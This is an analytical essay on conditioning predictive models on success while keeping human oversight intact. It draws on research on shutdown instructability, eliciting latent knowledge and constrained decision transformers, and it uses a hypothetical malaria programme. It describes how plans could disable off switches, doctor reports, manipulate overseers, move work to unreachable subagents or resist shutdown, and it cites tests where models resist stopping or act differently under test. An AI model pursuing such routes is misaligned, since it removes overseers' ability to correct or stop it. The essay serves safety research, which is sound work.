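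Splitting a large request into many small ones keeps each result within what a human could produce, but the pieces have to run in parallel. If someone feeds the results of one run into the next, the model's input shows years of research appearing overnight, which again suggests an AI author. The risk also accumulates across separate runs. If each has an independent 1% chance of predicting a hostile AI, a user can expect about one such prediction in 100 runs.

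The most dependable advice is to ask the model for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest working through a list of increasingly improbable prompts and stopping when the answers no longer improve, because a more extreme prompt would then add risk without improving the answer. They accept that this limits what one can ask for, since a request for something no conceivable human society could do practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI.

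### How far human data protect

If the model does predict people, its plans should rarely involve defeating oversight, because people rarely do that. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes a related argument about the worst case, human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and few people with such control would accept extinction. An AI that took control and allowed extinction would therefore imitate people very poorly, and training an imitator penalises such differences.

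Cohen and Hutter also answer the objection that an imitator might learn to "achieve this goal in the best possible way", because that is a shorter description than "achieve it as a person would", and might take over the world to make sure it succeeds. They reply that the imitator has to fit all its data, and no human has ever planned optimally in that sense. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who seizes the world's resources to perfect it.

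Another objection is that a model could come to treat its own past actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue the story by taking over. The reply is that the story's human author wouldn't know how to take over the world. The author can have the character succeed in the story, but typing the character's actions into a real computer would achieve nothing.

These replies are convincing about extinction but weaker about oversight. People do switch off alarms, ignore inspectors and hide problems from regulators, and a model of people should predict that they sometimes will. Disabling one off switch also takes far less skill than conquering the world, so an action copied from a story might work. And records of people whom others could stop are weak evidence of what those people would do if nobody could stop them. Human data make shutdown-avoiding plans rare, which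 is real protection when queries are modest, but they don't rule such plans out.

### What an imitator can't rule out

Two of the same researchers helped identify a weakness in this protection. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a Bayesian imitator, which keeps many hypotheses about how people behave and weights each by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. Its predictions are uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it has to assign some probability to actions people would never take, especially if a short rule describes those actions.

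One hypothesis is that the malaria team behaves normally. A second adds the clause "but if the programme ever receives a suspension order on a Sunday, pursue eradication by whatever means work best". If no such order has ever arrived, the two hypotheses fit the data equally well, and the second is less plausible only because its description is longer. If the clause adds 20 bits, the second hypothesis has at least 2^−20 of the first's weight, or about one part in a million.

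More data doesn't remove this probability, because it rules out only clauses about events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur rises extraordinarily slowly as the record grows, so there is nearly always a simple event that hasn't happened yet. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

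A one-in-a-million chance of such behaviour hardly matters when someone samples from the imitator directly, and Cohen and colleagues agree that the behaviour would seldom appear. The danger comes from selecting for success, which can make the behaviour more likely. For an easy goal, the increase is small. But if ordinary plans succeed only once in a million tries and the strange behaviour always works, the strange behaviour makes up about half of the successes.

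Cohen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the imitator. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that such a penalty is equivalent to the exponential weighting mentioned earlier, so their result is relevant to conditioning. If successes get a reward of zero and failures get a reward of negative infinity, the weighting becomes ordinary conditioning on success.

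In one experiment, an agent based on the language model Mixtral played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and it had a fixed budget for departing from Mixtral's predictions. With the larger of two budgets, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a safe, middling score. Starting this pattern used up much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none, because Mixtral predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching 89% of the time.

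Even with the smaller budget of 10 nats, a unit of information, many replies were silent. Conditioning complete histories on an outcome with a probability of one in 22,026 shifts the distribution by the same amount, since e^10 is about 22,026. Conditioning on a one-in-a-million success shifts it further. The researchers doubted that the teacher kept saying nothing in even one in 22,000 real training conversations, so the imitator had probably made this simple behaviour more likely than it was among people.

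This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive. The theorem concerns an idealised reasoner that no computer could run. The experiment produced an unhelpful teacher, not a system that resisted shutdown, and it didn't test the claim that plans that nearly maximise reward are simple. But the results explain how a model of people can disable oversight only rarely, yet hard selection for success can still find those rare cases.

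Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible hypotheses. Suppose three hypotheses about a careful team disagree about a suspension order:

| Response | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 90% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Negotiate | 9.9% | 19.99% | 15% | 9.9% |
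| Disable oversight | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

The imitator's column adds up to 89.9% because the imitator asks a person what to do in the remaining 10.1% of cases. If one of the hypotheses is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the real team does, so an action the team would never take gets zero probability, and conditioning can't raise it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) shows that the requests for help quickly become less frequent.

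Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator. Training several networks and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns is a rough approximation, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the networks might overlook the same possibility. The method also protects only against actions the demonstrators never take. If the team disables oversight once in a thousand projects, the imitator may do so too, and conditioning on success can make it do so more often.

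### What shutdown tests can tell us

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) found that seven language models usually stopped when told to, but resistance varied considerably between models and settings. These results are indirect evidence about pure predictors, because developers have also trained such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their effects. Both the resistance and the obedience could come from that training.

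The tests are more direct evidence about the AI systems a predictor might be asked to predict. If current systems usually stop when told to, an accurate model of a programme they run should predict that they usually stop. This is mildly reassuring for queries about the present, but much less so for queries about a programme in 2036, which might use very different systems.

The tests also leave out the behaviour that matters most here, which is manipulating an operator into never asking the model to stop. Biyani and colleagues measured whether a model complies with a request to stop, so a model that prevented the request this way would get a perfect score. They covered only software work and goals given in the models' instructions. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

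Testing a finished assistant may not show which underlying predictor is safer. Tice and colleagues gave their four models the same further training. The model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI chose the worse action more often than the model trained on ordinary text before this further training, but less often afterward. To learn about a predictor, researchers would have to test it before such training, for instance by giving it the same success query with different stated authors and counting the shutdown-avoiding plans for each.

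## What it means for oversight to remain intact

A report that the malaria programme ran without interruption for ten years fits three different histories. In one, health ministers read the trial data every quarter, had no objections and voted to continue. In another, a minister who meant to suspend the programme lost an election the week before the vote. In the third, the ministers could not have suspended it, because the programme had cut the link between their control panel and its servers, or had sent them only data that would keep them content.

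The report contains the same line whether the minister approved of the programme, failed to stop it only by chance, or was prevented by the plan from stopping it. Only the last is a failure of oversight. When the programme continues by chance, oversight still works, because the minister's successor could have stopped it the next day. Someone who carries out that plan may meet a less accommodating minister who stops the programme, which is bad for the malaria goal but leaves people in control.

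"No shutdown occurred" is therefore the wrong condition to add to a query. It is true in all three histories, and it excludes some of the best other histories, such as one in which the ministers halted the programme for six months, fixed a problem and restarted it. "Shutdown remained possible" instead concerns what would have happened if the ministers had ordered a shutdown, including at every point when they didn't.

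### Orders that nobody gave

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, express this difference mathematically. Their running example is a chatbot rewarded in training for keeping people talking. The chatbot acts first, perhaps by steering the conversation. The human then decides whether to ask it to stop (H = 0 if so). The chatbot acts again, and S = 0 means that it and any subagents (other AI systems it has set to work) have shut down. U measures how good the outcome is for the human, with zero as neutral.

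A system is *obedient* if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The expression do(H = 0) means inserting a request to stop, whatever the human would have chosen, and working out the consequences. An obedient chatbot closes whenever anyone asks, and would have closed for the users who never asked. A system is only *obedient on distribution* if

P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0

which means that nobody ever asks it to stop and finds it still running. A chatbot with a broken close button meets this condition if its users are all too absorbed to try the button.

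Suppose a predictor generates 1,000 histories of the malaria programme. In 900 the off switch works, and the ministers order a halt in 90 of these, and the programme halts every time. In the other 100 the programme has disabled the switch and doctored its reports, so the ministers never order a halt. No order fails, so the programme is obedient on distribution. But if someone inserted an order into every history, it would work in only 900.

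Someone testing a predictive model could easily make the same mistake by writing an order to stop into the prompt and letting the model continue. The model treats the order as evidence that the switch works, because in this example ministers give orders only where it does. It therefore predicts that the programme always stops, although the correct figure for obedience is 90%. To get that figure, the tester has to settle the earlier events, including the state of the switch, before adding the order.

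*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines a working off switch in the same hypothetical way. The switch works in a given state if the system would end up shut down after waiting for the human and receiving the reply "off", whether or not the human actually gives that reply.

### Knowing when to object

A system that obeys shutdown requests can still do harm if the people in charge no longer know when to make them. Carey and Everitt give an example in which a human wants an AI system off half of the time. The human asks for shutdown exactly when they want it, but if the system manipulates them, they sometimes fail to ask. One proposed design, *utility indifference*, compensates the system for any shutdown so that it has no reason to resist. In this example, such a system manipulates the human and then obeys them, and the human's average outcome is a loss of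 1/4.

Overseers can lose track even when nothing manipulates them. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, says that vigilance decays when people monitor a process that rarely demands action. Ministers who have approved 39 quarterly reviews may not read the fortieth closely. The article also cites a study of 41 oversight policies, which concluded that they rely on a human check that people cannot perform. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as monitoring plus intervening. They say that to intervene, people must understand when action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. Otherwise, they warn, people may be responsible for preventing harm but have no power to prevent it.

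Carey and Everitt call the missing ingredient *vigilance*. A human is vigilant if

E[U | observations] < E[U if shut down | observations] implies H = 0

A vigilant user asks for shutdown whenever the information they have makes stopping the better choice on average, given how the system actually behaves. A user who can tell that a chatbot is making them miserable and closes it is vigilant, and so is a nervous user who closes it more often than necessary.

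A system could satisfy both definitions by making itself indispensable. If the malaria programme has replaced every clinic, stopping it might kill patients, and vigilant ministers would then leave it running even if it was doing a poor job. Carey and Everitt therefore add *caution*, which requires that

E[U if shut down] ≥ 0

so that people can stop the system without ending up worse off than the neutral level. A cautious programme would keep the old clinics able to take over.

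A system is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system does the human no net harm on average. A vigilant human asks the system to stop whenever stopping would be better, and an obedient system then stops. At all other times, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so the result is no worse than always stopping. Caution ensures that always stopping would do no net harm on average.

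This guarantee applies to a particular system with particular people, so the same programme could be shutdown instructable under attentive ministers but not under distracted ones. It also covers behaviour in every situation that might arise, whereas a success query returns one history at a time.

Good results alone don't show that anyone was in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates people into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down exactly when they would like it to, a property called *shutdown alignment*, but it would fail a person who simply wanted it to obey. Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it would leave people at least as well off as shutting it down would, however their values or behaviour changed, provided they stayed as vigilant as before. Nayebi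 proves the related result that a system can be *corrigible*, meaning open to correction and shutdown, and still do harm on average, or be beneficial and still resist control.

### Four hard cases

The table compares four conditions that someone might add to the malaria query with four ways in which oversight could fail.

| Condition in the query | Ministers misinformed | Ministers persuaded never to object | Switch disabled until the last month | Work moved to a system the switch doesn't reach |
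|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shut the programme down | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| The programme obeyed every order to stop | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it if nobody gave an order | Allows it if nobody gave an order |
| The off switch worked on the final day | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| At every moment, an order would have stopped all the programme's work | Allows it | Allows it | Rules it out | Rules it out |

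**Misinformed ministers** still have a working switch, so the obedience condition is met. The vigilance condition often fails, but it is assessed using only the information the ministers have. Suppose stopping a programme is worth 0 and 100 programmes have equally reassuring reports. Ninety are worth 10 each, and the other ten are hidden disasters worth −50 each. Continuing is worth 4 on average, so ministers who let all 100 continue count as vigilant, even though they would have stopped the ten disasters if they had known more. If the disasters were worth −150 each, the average would be −6 and the same ministers would not count as vigilant.

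*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers a stricter standard, under which overseers are effective only if they have causal power, epistemic access (roughly, adequate knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Ministers who can't tell the ten disasters from the other 90 lack epistemic access, regardless of the average. The required level of access depends on the context, so a query would have to specify what the ministers knew.

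**Ministers persuaded never to object** are harder to detect. Suppose they promise in the second year never to use the switch, and the programme then goes so well that stopping it would never have been better. They count as vigilant for the whole ten years. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), which is sceptical of the usual arguments that shutdown is a hard problem, separates the requirement to shut down on request from the requirement not to try to prevent requests. A programme that talked the ministers into their promise fails the second requirement even if nothing goes wrong. If the ministers made the promise on their own, the programme has done nothing to prevent a request, but they still lack fitting intentions because they are no longer willing to act on a risk.

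Ministers may also leave a programme alone because they have checked it carefully and approved it. One way to tell approval from other reasons for leaving it alone is to ask what they would do if a batch of drugs turned out to be poisonous. Ministers who had approved the programme would stop it.

Shutdown instructability still permits some manipulation. As Carey and Everitt point out, a system might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the harm, a vigilant person has no need to stop the system.

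A shutdown switch that is disabled until the last month would still pass any test run only at the end. Carey and Everitt's basic model has a single shutdown request, but they suggest applying the model separately at every time step. Obedience then fails in each month that the switch is disabled. Nayebi's definition for longer interactions explicitly covers every round before shutdown.

Keeping oversight intact also means preventing slow losses of control. Nayebi adds a measure that rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control, and forbids any action expected to raise it more than doing nothing would. Suppose the programme takes over a few of the health ministry's duties each quarter, raising the measure by 0.02 each time. No single step disables anything, but after 40 quarters the measure is at 0.8 and few officials still know how to run a clinic.

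A query with an end date also doesn't cover what happens after that date. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine, for every possible system, whether it will ever violate these conditions. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so the query needs an end date, and someone has to choose one late enough for the answer to be useful.

**Moving work to another system** violates obedience directly, because S = 0 requires the subagents to stop too. Nayebi requires every subagent a system creates to meet the same conditions in all later rounds, including the conditions on any subagents of its own. Neither definition settles which systems count as part of the programme. A delivery company hired by the programme isn't obviously a subagent, but its own AI systems might go on spending the budget after the ministers give their order.

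Stopping everything at once may also be dangerous. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system in charge of an electricity network, and suggest that shutdown should ideally mean that the system ends its influence on the world and hands control back responsibly.

A better condition for the malaria query would be that, at every moment, an order from the ministers would have safely stopped all work done on the programme's behalf, and that the ministers knew enough and were willing to give that order when they had reason to. This covers all four cases, but only if the condition is true in the histories the model generates.

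### A report of oversight and the fact

A statement in the prompt that oversight remained intact may be false, just as the report of success may be. The problem is worse for oversight, because ministers and auditors deceived by the same doctored data would sign the statement in good faith.

There is also less evidence to observe for intact oversight than for the end of malaria, which would show up in clinics, because a shutdown order that nobody gave leaves no trace. Regular test shutdowns would help, and a query could mention them. They would show that the switch worked on the day of the test for the systems it reached, but not that the ministers would know when to use it.

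Hubinger and colleagues compare a predictor's training data to the view from a set of cameras. They aim to find safe uses for a model that predicts only what the cameras would show. But they acknowledge that planning directly with a predictor would probably require some access to its *latent knowledge*, meaning what it represents about the world beyond the cameras. Carrying out a plan from the malaria query is an example of planning directly with a predictor.

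### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's devices, using a predictor that predicts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, and carries them out. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce video that looks just as good.

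If the predictor correctly forecasts the video from a camera that someone is going to tamper with, it presumably represents the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues want to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal representation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in cases people can't judge.

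Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only when people can't judge correctly, such as when someone has fooled them. If the training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator does better because it reproduces them.

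For the malaria programme, the question would be whether the ministers could have stopped it in its fifth year. A direct translator would answer no if the predictor represented the link to the servers as severed. A human simulator would answer as the ministers would after reading their doctored reports, so it would be wrong when those reports hid a loss of control, which is when the question matters.

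Even an honest reporter might not detect the persuaded ministers. Christiano and colleagues focus on a narrow version of the problem, in which people ask about events they could understand, such as whether someone has replaced the diamond. They admit that this leaves out subtle manipulation. In their example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer, and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips, without noticing anything wrong in between.

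Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest comparing many possible worlds that would have looked equally good beforehand. If the person takes up paperclips only after that one advertisement, the decision is suspect. A user could also check whether the ministers give up their switch in most versions of the programme or only after one particular presentation. But good judgement can also depend on unusual conditions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, so a rare decision isn't necessarily the result of manipulation.

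### What researchers have answered since 2021

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. Most of the clear answers so far concern why it is hard. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which assess proposals from a public contest, explain why one group of proposals fails. These proposals relied on detecting a human simulator by its usefulness for other tasks that involve predicting people. But training could produce a scrambled human simulator that is useless for those tasks and still simpler and faster than a direct translator.

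*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. It calls an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches the system's own best guess. For a sufficiently capable system with enough information, truthful and honest answers are the same, so rewarding true answers might produce honesty, but developers can reward only what they can check.

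If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system learns to reproduce the evaluator's judgements, including the mistakes. For example, if the people who label the training examples always overlook one way of disabling a switch, the system that scores best will overlook it too. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator of the evaluator. No method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system. Friedl and colleagues add that their results also cover systems that aren't agents, including Scientist AI, whose designers offer a partial answer.

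The theorem for perfect feedback shows that training could go wrong, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. It assumes that training doesn't favour any one system over others that perform equally well. Real training methods do favour some systems, though nobody knows whether they favour honest reporters. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution but suggest feedback based on a model's internal workings. They also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues regarded the mismatch between a person's concepts and a model's as a crucial part of the problem. It could easily arise here, because "the ministers were able to stop it" may not correspond to any single thing that a predictor represents.

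There is more encouraging evidence that models have the relevant knowledge and that it can be found. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises studies in which language models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct, and researchers found patterns related to truth inside networks without using labelled answers. The paper proposes training a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, with each evaluator's quality stated, and then asking for an ideal evaluator's judgement. That request goes beyond the training data, so the method depends on extrapolation, as a decision transformer does when asked for a higher return than any in its training data.

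## Asking for success with oversight intact

A user who worries about shutdown-avoiding plans can put oversight into the query. Instead of asking how malaria ended, the user asks how it ended while health ministers could still stop the programme. Let S mean that the programme succeeded, and let O mean that oversight stayed intact, with ministers who could always have stopped the work and knew when to. The predictor then samples from

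P(plan | S, O) = P(S, O | plan) × P(plan) / P(S, O)

If a plan violates O in every history, the first factor on the right is zero, and the predictor never returns it, however often the plan succeeds. A low base rate gives weaker protection, because a large enough likelihood ratio can overcome it.

The table uses invented numbers to apply this to a very ambitious version of the malaria goal. Ordinary plans all leave oversight intact and succeed 0.1% of the time. Plans that remove the off switch succeed half the time, and so do plans that keep the switch but misinform the ministers.

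| Plan | Share before conditioning | Successes per million histories | Share given success | Share given success and a working switch | Share given success and a complete O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 989 | 15% | 66% | 100% |
| Removes the off switch | 1% | 5,000 | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Keeps the switch, misinforms ministers | 0.1% | 500 | 8% | 34% | 0% |

When success is the only condition, about 85% of the plans the model returns undermine oversight. Also requiring a working shutdown switch lowers this to 34%. If the oversight condition O is complete, only ordinary plans remain, provided that the model correctly judges which histories satisfy O.

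Even when O is complete, conditioning on it can produce a plan that satisfies O only by luck. Suppose an otherwise ordinary plan hires a delivery firm whose software ignores stop orders in one history out of five. Conditioning on O removes those histories but keeps the others, so the user may still receive the plan. Whoever carries it out then has a one-in-five chance of losing control of the deliveries.

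### Getting a model to apply the condition

Some methods are faster than generating histories and discarding the failures. But Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, call exact constraints "doubly hard" for models that write one word at a time, because both the constraint and the model's distribution are difficult to work with. *Conditional Sampling from Frozen Generative Models* says that generative models often have difficulty producing rare samples, and that methods based on repeated sampling can require too much computation to be practical.

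Enforcing some constraints on text is now a solved problem. *Guaranteed generation from large language models* describes a method that satisfied every constraint in its tests while barely changing the model's distribution otherwise. Those constraints concerned the wording of a text and a reversal of its sentiment. A program can check such conditions by inspecting the finished text, but it can't check in the same way whether the ministers could have stopped the programme in its fifth year.

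Most users would just write the condition O into the prompt, but neither a pure predictor nor a chatbot applies it as an exact filter. A pure predictor takes the sentence as a report, which may be false. For a chatbot it is an instruction, and *The Law of Stop* points out that even a firmly worded instruction to allow shutdown is only one more consideration for the model to weigh.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* suggests training a model to recognise many separately labelled conditions. It compares two hypothetical models, one trained on the sum of a niceness score and a correctness score, and the other trained on the two scores separately. Asking the first for a high total could produce an answer that is very nice but wrong, whereas the second lets the user ask for both qualities. In the malaria query, a single score for a "good outcome" would let a large fall in cases make up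 for a disabled switch. Separate labels for success, a working switch and accurate reports would prevent that trade-off.

### Blocking one route and getting its neighbour

After the user requires a working switch, a third of the returned plans involve misinforming the ministers instead. Yudkowsky calls this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. In the essay of that name, designers tell an AI to make people happy and then keep adding penalties for methods they dislike. If they rule out giving people heroin, the AI is very likely to find another chemical or trick that works in almost the same way. Companies sometimes respond to new laws similarly, by replacing a banned practice with one that barely complies.

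The essay says the problem arises only if the system is pursuing consequences or running some other kind of search, in a domain too complicated for anyone to list all the relevant alternatives. A designer can forbid the centre square in noughts and crosses and be certain that no other square plays the same role, but nobody can be certain that forbidding one way to mislead a health ministry leaves no others. The designers must also lack a complete definition of what they want. A chess program doesn't need endless patches, because its programmers can define checkmate exactly.

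A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the real example of Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program, which designed strategies for a naval wargame. According to the comment, the organisers several times changed the rules, only for Eurisko to find a similar strategy that the new rules still allowed.

A conditioned predictor behaves differently from Eurisko. An optimiser that can't remove the switch would misinform the ministers every time, because misinforming them works 50% of the time and ordinary plans work 0.1% of the time, whereas the predictor misinforms them in 34% of cases. The condition doesn't add any histories in which the ministers are misled. There are 500 such successes and 989 ordinary ones, both before and after the user mentions the switch. Misinformation makes up a larger share only because the condition excludes 5,000 other successes.

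However, the user can end up doing the missing search themselves. Someone who reads a plan, spots a violation, adds a condition and tries again will eventually get a plan with no violation they can see, because this process filters out obvious violations and keeps subtle ones.

A badly chosen condition can raise the share of bad plans. Suppose half of the ordinary successes included a pause that the ministers ordered, and none of the violations did. Asking for a programme that nobody halted would then leave about 495 ordinary successes and 5,500 violations, raising the share of violations from 85% to 92%.

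The natural fix is to add conditions, and requiring both a working switch and accurate reports leaves only ordinary plans in the example. But a real predictor would also give some probability to plans that undermine oversight in other ways. Suppose the user overlooks a method that appears in ten histories per million and works half the time. It adds five successes to the 989 from ordinary plans, so about 0.5% of the returned plans use it. If the goal is a hundred times harder for ordinary plans, only about ten of them succeed, and the overlooked method accounts for a third of the results. Users therefore have to anticipate more obscure violations as the goal gets harder.

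In his essay, Yudkowsky considers a single general instruction, "do X, but not low-value X". This would work if the AI's concept of low value included everything that people consider low in value. He doubts that a human-made set of examples could teach such a complicated concept, and prefers to list what an AI may do and exclude the rest. For the malaria programme, the user could allow bed nets, drug trials and published monthly data, and reject any history containing other kinds of action. This excludes violations nobody thought of, but it also excludes the unfamiliar good ideas that make a predictor worth using.

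*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* examines whether an AI, given enough example restrictions, could infer the others that people would want rather than learn to manipulate the people who give them. This is more plausible for a language model, because predicting text well requires a rough concept of what people mean by a programme being under a ministry's control. The model can apply that concept to cases the user never listed. The concept may still be imprecise in borderline cases, where conditioning on success puts the most pressure on it.

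### When the model misjudges some violations

Suppose the user writes a complete O, but the model wrongly classifies oversight as intact in 1% of the histories that violate it. Of the 5,500 successful violations per million histories, 55 pass. The accepted plans also include the 989 ordinary successes, so about 5% of them are violations. The odds rule gives the same answer, since violations outnumber ordinary plans among the successes by about 5.6 to 1, and a 1% error rate reduces these odds to 0.056 to 1.

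A judge that catches 99% of violations therefore still accepts some bad plans, and one in 19 of the plans it accepts is bad. To get below one in 100, it can miss at most about 0.18% of violations. If the judge that catches 99% also wrongly rejects half of the ordinary plans, about one in 10 accepted plans is bad.

A second check helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of violations would let through about one bad plan per two million histories. If the same doctored reports fool both checks, all 55 bad plans still pass. Asking the same model again in different words is closer to this second case.

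*Using predictors in corrigible systems* says that some labels will probably be subtly wrong, especially if AI systems produce them. It argues that this is much less worrying than a mistake in a reward function, because nothing is maximising the labels. That reasoning is reasonable for easy requests. The next table keeps the 1% error rate and the two kinds of violation, and changes only how often ordinary plans succeed.

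| Success rate of ordinary plans | Ordinary successes per million histories | Accepted plans that violate O |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98,900 | 0.06% |
| 1% | 9,890 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 989 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 36% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 85% |
| Never | 0 | 100% |

Choosing an easier goal improves the result more reliably than improving the condition's wording. A user who asks how one district halved its malaria cases is probably near the top of the table, where an imperfect judge is good enough. For the harder goals near the bottom, the same judge and wording produce mostly violations.

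### The price of a rarer condition

Someone generating histories and discarding the failures needs about 154 of them to get one success, and about 1,011 to get one success with oversight intact, which is less than seven times as many. The ratio shows how heavily success depends on undermining oversight. If requiring intact oversight removed only a few successes, it would add almost no work.

A plan that passes may also have succeeded by luck. If every ordinary plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of eradicating malaria, the one the model returns will almost certainly fail when someone tries it, though the ministers will keep control of the programme.

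Forged reports also make up a larger share of the accepted histories when the condition is rarer. Suppose one history in a million contains a hidden AI that forges reports of both success and intact oversight. In the main example, this adds one history to the 989. If ordinary plans succeeded only once in a million attempts, about half of the accepted histories would be forgeries.

*Conditioning generative models with restrictions*, an essay on using predictors for AI safety research, recommends mild conditions and adds that their order matters. A new religion that sees dignity only in human work could delay powerful AI, but a model might attribute such a large change in values to a deceptive AI manipulating people. The simulated history would therefore need to start with a more plausible event, such as an American ban on exporting chip designs, that makes such an AI unlikely before the religion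 spreads.

### Returning no plan

The program around the predictor can refuse to return a plan if success with oversight intact is too rare. In the example, mistaken judgements let through 55 violations per million histories. To keep these below 1% of accepted plans, the program needs at least 5,445 genuine successes per million, or about one history in 184. The example has only one in 1,011, so the program should refuse, and the user should try an easier goal.

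To apply this rule, someone has to estimate the error rate by testing the model on histories where people already know whether oversight held. The estimate may be too low for violations that people can't recognise.

A program should not keep sampling until something passes. If no plan can reach the goal while oversight is intact, the program should return nothing. But with a 1% error rate, about one history in 18,000 still passes, and it always violates O. More computing power makes this failure more likely because the program can draw more samples.

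A decision transformer outputs an action for whatever numbers the user enters, even if no behaviour could satisfy them all at once. Rejecting a combination requires a separate estimate of how common it is.

### Experiments with high return and low cost

The closest experiments to joint conditioning come from safe reinforcement learning, where researchers give each action a cost as well as a reward. The cost might count collisions, or moments when a robot exceeds a speed limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) extends the ordinary decision transformer with a *cost-to-go*, the total cost still to come:

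Ĉ(t) = c(t) + c(t+1) + … + c(T)

A user enters a high return and a low cost, and a model trained on records labeled with both predicts actions. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that with unlimited data this is Bayesian conditioning on both values.

They also prove a limit on how far the results can differ from the request:

gap ≤ C × ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

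H is the number of steps, ε limits the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, and C is a constant. The *coverage* α is the share of recorded attempts that achieved both the requested return and the requested cost, measured at the starting point where that share is smallest. In the malaria example, coverage falls from one in 154 for success alone to one in 1,011 for success with oversight intact, so the limit becomes about 6.5 times looser. A loose limit allows large errors but doesn't show that they occur. For costs, the theorem as written limits only how far the actual cost can fall below the target. The same argument should also cover costs above the target, which matter more for safety.

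Bai and colleagues tested the CDT on 34 simulated tasks with robots and cars. They trained one model per task on records of earlier attempts and evaluated it at three cost limits without retraining. They compared the CDT with their own system, the Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer (RCDT). In the table, a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit, and returns are scaled so that 0 is the worst in the records and 1 is the best.

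| Tasks | CDT return | CDT cost | RCDT return | RCDT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 SafetyGym robot tasks | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 8 BulletSafetyGym robot tasks | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 9 driving tasks | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The CDT's average cost exceeded the limit in 11 of the 34 tasks and reached 3.45 times the limit in the worst one, although the CDT looks almost safe when its costs are averaged across tasks. RCDT exceeded the limit in five tasks and reached 2.46 times the limit at worst. These figures are also averages over many attempts, so a model whose average is within the limit on a task can still exceed it in some attempts. Occasional violations may be acceptable for a speed limit, but even one attempt in which a system escapes its overseers could be unacceptable.

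Bai and colleagues conclude that asking for a high return and a low cost is unreliable when few attempts in the data achieved both. They explored this by removing records from five speed-limited running tasks. In one test they discarded the attempts with the highest returns. On the simulated cheetah, the CDT's cost rose as they discarded more, from 0.04 with all the data to 0.48, 0.65 and then 1.64 with only the lowest-scoring 60% of attempts. In another they kept only the best and worst attempts. The one-legged hopper's cost reached 1.50 with a fifth of the attempts from each end, but was back at 0.27 with a tenth from each end.

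Those were the only two of the CDT's 30 reduced-data results above the limit. Costs usually rose as data became scarcer, but not steadily. The experiments also removed attempts according to their return rather than their safety. The results support the conclusion about scarce data, but they aren't enough to predict when a particular model will fail.

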